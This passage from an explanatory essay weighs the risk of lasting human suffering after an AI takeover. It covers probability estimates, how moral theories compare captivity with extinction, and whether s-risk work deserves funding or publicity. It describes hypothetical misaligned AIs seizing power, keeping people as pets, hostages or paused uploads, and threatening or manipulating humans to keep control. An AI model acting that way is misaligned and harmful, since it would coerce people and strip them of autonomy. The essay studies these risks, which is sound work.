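The second condition, whether the AI keeps anyone, has the widest range in the table and is where Greenblatt and Yudkowsky disagree most. A higher *k* would not necessarily make misery more likely, because if AIs keep humans more often due to being kinder, the people they keep should also fare better.

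Whether the preserved minds are running matters mainly when an AI keeps people as brain records. A commenter argued that an AI would leave its uploads paused until it had a use for them, because paused uploads take fewer resources. Greenblatt agreed that people who are never restarted are effectively dead, but he thought running some of them would take so few resources that an AI with any motive to do so probably would.

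The fourth condition is the hardest to estimate. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an AI that keeps humans as "pets", which limits what humanity can become but does not cause immense suffering. Many outcomes could be like this. Averages can mislead, because the AI's motive affects both whether it keeps people and how it treats them. Suppose the AI cares slightly about humans in 30 percent of takeovers and makes them miserable in 5 percent of those cases. In another 1 percent of takeovers, it keeps them as hostages or out of malice and makes them miserable in 90 percent of those cases. Caring AIs then make people miserable in 1.5 percent of all takeovers and hostile ones in 0.9 percent, so hostile AIs account for more than half as many miserable outcomes as caring ones, despite being thirty times rarer.

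Long duration and the lack of an exit may also go together, because an AI that prevents its captives from dying has already done much of what it needs to keep them for centuries. But an AI that lets people die when they choose could still rule a miserable population for a very long time, if each generation had children before choosing to die.

Breaking an event into steps can make it look too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky has called this the "multiple-stage fallacy." He argues that people forget that someone who survives the early stages is probably stronger than they thought, and that they overlook routes that skip a stage. Giving all six conditions in the table an even chance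 would produce the same 2 percent, and that estimate would deserve the same suspicion.

### How moral views compare bad survival with extinction

Sotala and Gloor score a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and never existing as 0. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, would therefore judge eight billion miserable captives to be worse than no one at all, and worse the longer they lived. Eight billion people held for a million years would live the equivalent of 10^14 lifetimes of 80 years each.

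But the survivors might one day get free. If humanity could then go on to have 10^20 happy lives, a number from one of Sotala and Gloor's examples, captivity would be better than extinction as long as the chance of recovery was above

10^14 / 10^20 = 1 in a million.

A classical utilitarian might therefore prefer terrible captivity with a faint hope of rescue to a painless end. Some philosophers argue more broadly that avoiding extinction preserves humanity's ability to discover what matters and act on it. DiGiovanni's guide includes the reply that an AI which has permanently disempowered humans has already taken that ability away. If the takeover is permanent, there is no chance of recovery, and extinction is the better outcome on this view.

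The size of the lost future also affects which outcome a classical utilitarian should work harder to prevent. Extinction would lose 10^20 happy lives. Captivity without recovery would lose the same number and add 10^14 lifetimes of misery, which makes it worse by only one part in a million, so the more likely disaster should get most of the attention. But if the AI copied its captives until there were 10^20 miserable lives in place of the happy ones, captivity would be twice as bad as extinction.

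Suffering-focused views give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. On the strictest version, no amount of happiness can make up for torture, so a one in a million chance of a wonderful future would not make up for the captives' suffering. Others hold that it is good to make existing people happy, but that there is no need to create happy people. They can still think extinction is terrible because it would kill billions who want to live, but they would not count the 10^20 people who never come to exist as a further loss. They would probably consider lasting misery worse than extinction, though how much worse depends on how bad they think it is to kill people against their will.

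On a rights-based view, killing everyone violates the right to life, while keeping people in misery violates their rights to freedom and humane treatment. Sotala and Gloor add that leaving a suffering mind with no way out could violate its right to autonomy. Many people who believe in rights consider torture absolutely forbidden, but they usually think the same of murder, so these prohibitions do not settle which is worse. A natural way to compare the two outcomes is to ask what the victims would accept. By that test, captivity is worst when the captives would rather die and the AI will not let them, because the AI is then also overriding their choice about their own lives.

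On preference-based views, the answer also depends on what people want, which varies. A commenter on Greenblatt's post thought that many religious people would choose an ordinary death over being uploaded and sold to aliens, while someone else might accept almost anything to see their grandchildren grow up. It is unclear whose preferences to use, since the studies of locked-in patients suggest that people often cope better than healthy people expect. Children born in captivity are a further problem, because they had no preferences before they existed. The philosopher Christoph Fehige argued that creating a person with a satisfied preference is no better than creating nobody, but that a frustrated preference is bad. On his view, each new generation of unwilling captives would add to the harm, and a contented generation would not offset it.

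The ranking also depends on how painful extinction would be and how harsh captivity would be. Most of these views still agree that permanent, inescapable misery would be worse than a quick extinction. They disagree much more about how many times worse, which matters when the probabilities of the two outcomes are so different.

### Whether a tiny probability should decide anything

In the middle column, lasting misery is 67 times less likely than extinction, so it contributes the same expected harm if it is 67 times as bad. In the sceptical column, it would have to be 19,000 times as bad. Someone who thinks a million years of suffering is a million times worse than death would conclude that misery accounts for most of the expected harm even in the sceptical column.

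*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, supports part of this reasoning. They note that people tend to dismiss unlikely events as unrealistic, although an unlikely but very severe event can be as worrying as a more likely one. But they were writing about loss of control and extinction, and did not suggest that a sufficiently terrible outcome should outweigh everything else.

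Multiplying probabilities by harms gives strange results when the harm has no upper limit. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. However unlikely the victim thinks the reward is, the mugger can name one large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. In the same way, a scenario in which an AI hurts people for a billion years could dominate someone's decisions merely because its author chose a billion instead of a thousand.

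The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) argues that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. But whether a probability is small enough to ignore can depend on how finely the outcome is divided. Someone who ignored anything below 1 in 10,000 would take the middle column's 1 in 670 seriously, but could ignore all of it by dividing it into twenty equally likely scenarios of 1 in 13,400 each. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any rule for such choices has at least one of three unwelcome consequences. It sometimes requires risking everything for a minute chance of something enormous, sometimes requires refusing enormous gains to avoid a minute extra risk, or implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, as in Temkin's puzzle about torture and mosquito bites.

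Another approach, called maximin, considers only the worst possible outcome. Bostrom rejected it because, if extinction is the worst that can happen, it implies that everyone should start partying as though there were no tomorrow. Sotala and Gloor reply that some outcomes are worse than extinction, so maximin implies that people should prevent suffering. They are right about what it implies, but maximin ignores probability, which makes it even more vulnerable to far-fetched scenarios than multiplying probability by severity.

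A better reason for caution is that people can act only on probabilities they know how to change. DiGiovanni's guide discusses the worry that the long-term effects of our actions may be too unpredictable for us to tell whether they reduce s-risks. Work on alignment, for example, could make a good future more likely but also give a hostile AI something to threaten. He suggests concentrating on events that could fix conditions in place for a very long time, because we would then need to predict only what leads up to them. An AI takeover is such an event. But this helps only if somebody can tell which precautions make lasting misery less likely. Sotala and Gloor also concede that there is little reason to care about s-risks if they are exceedingly unlikely.

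The middle column's figure of 1 in 670 is not tiny by ordinary standards. It is higher than the chance that a typical British home will have a serious fire this year, and people insure against that. The objection to acting on tiny probabilities applies much better to the sceptical column. Since nobody knows which column is closer to the truth, it seems reasonable to spend something on finding out, without basing the budget on the largest imaginable harm.

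### Whether s-risks deserve more attention

Work on AI governance mostly concentrates on dangers other than large-scale suffering. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, treats extinction as the likely result of losing control of AI. Leighton and Veldran call large-scale suffering a moral blind spot. They write that a misaligned AI might, among other things, exploit humans as resources and hurt them to make them obey, and they want developers to assess how their systems affect suffering. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, proposes checking whether existing policies would also reduce suffering and changing them where they would not.

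80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work on the problem and calls the field highly neglected. If so, another researcher might achieve more here than in a crowded field. But 80,000 Hours only "sometimes" recommends this work, because it knows of fewer good opportunities in it than in its top priorities.

The neglect of these scenarios may be less serious than these numbers suggest, because anything that prevents an AI takeover also prevents the AI from keeping people captive. Greenblatt says most people should act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25 percent of humanity or 90 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, worrying that unusual scenarios distract from the likely one and comparing the discussion to philosophical games on the deck of the *Titanic*.

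Preventing a takeover would not deal with every s-risk, though, and some precautions matter only if prevention fails. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simple fallback goal to use if its main goal fails certain safety checks, so that a failure does less harm. Even this could go wrong, since a fallback goal of reducing suffering would give rivals a reason to threaten to cause it. Sotala and Gloor also recommend looking for measures that reduce either s-risks or the risk of extinction without raising the other, because people with very different values could support them. A few dozen specialists could look for such measures without taking much attention away from preventing a takeover.

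Publicizing the scenarios is more contentious than studying them. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* concedes that s-risks are less likely than extinction but argues that they might have more effect on powerful people, who have grown used to warnings that everyone could die. It points out that fear of hell led medieval nobles to pay for cathedrals and monasteries. It also proposes that regulators step in when an AI makes threats or manipulates people's emotions to keep control. This proposal is the best part of the case, because regulators could observe such behaviour without settling how likely extinction is.

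A commenter replied that if leaders ignore warnings about their children's deaths, it is probably not because death sounds too mild. S-risks are also more speculative, and comparisons with hell make them easier to dismiss as religion in scientific language. The essay's author answered that religious associations might help with some politicians. They might, but a politician persuaded by an image of hell could lose interest after learning how little evidence supports it.

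Research on frightening messages gives some support to both sides. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers and found that the messages generally changed people's attitudes and behaviour, and worked better when they also told people what they could do. Most of the studies concerned ordinary dangers such as disease. An official who hears about s-risks can fund research or require safety tests, but most other people can do little except support those measures. A vivid account of captivity that offers them nothing to do would mainly frighten them and mislead them about how much anyone knows.
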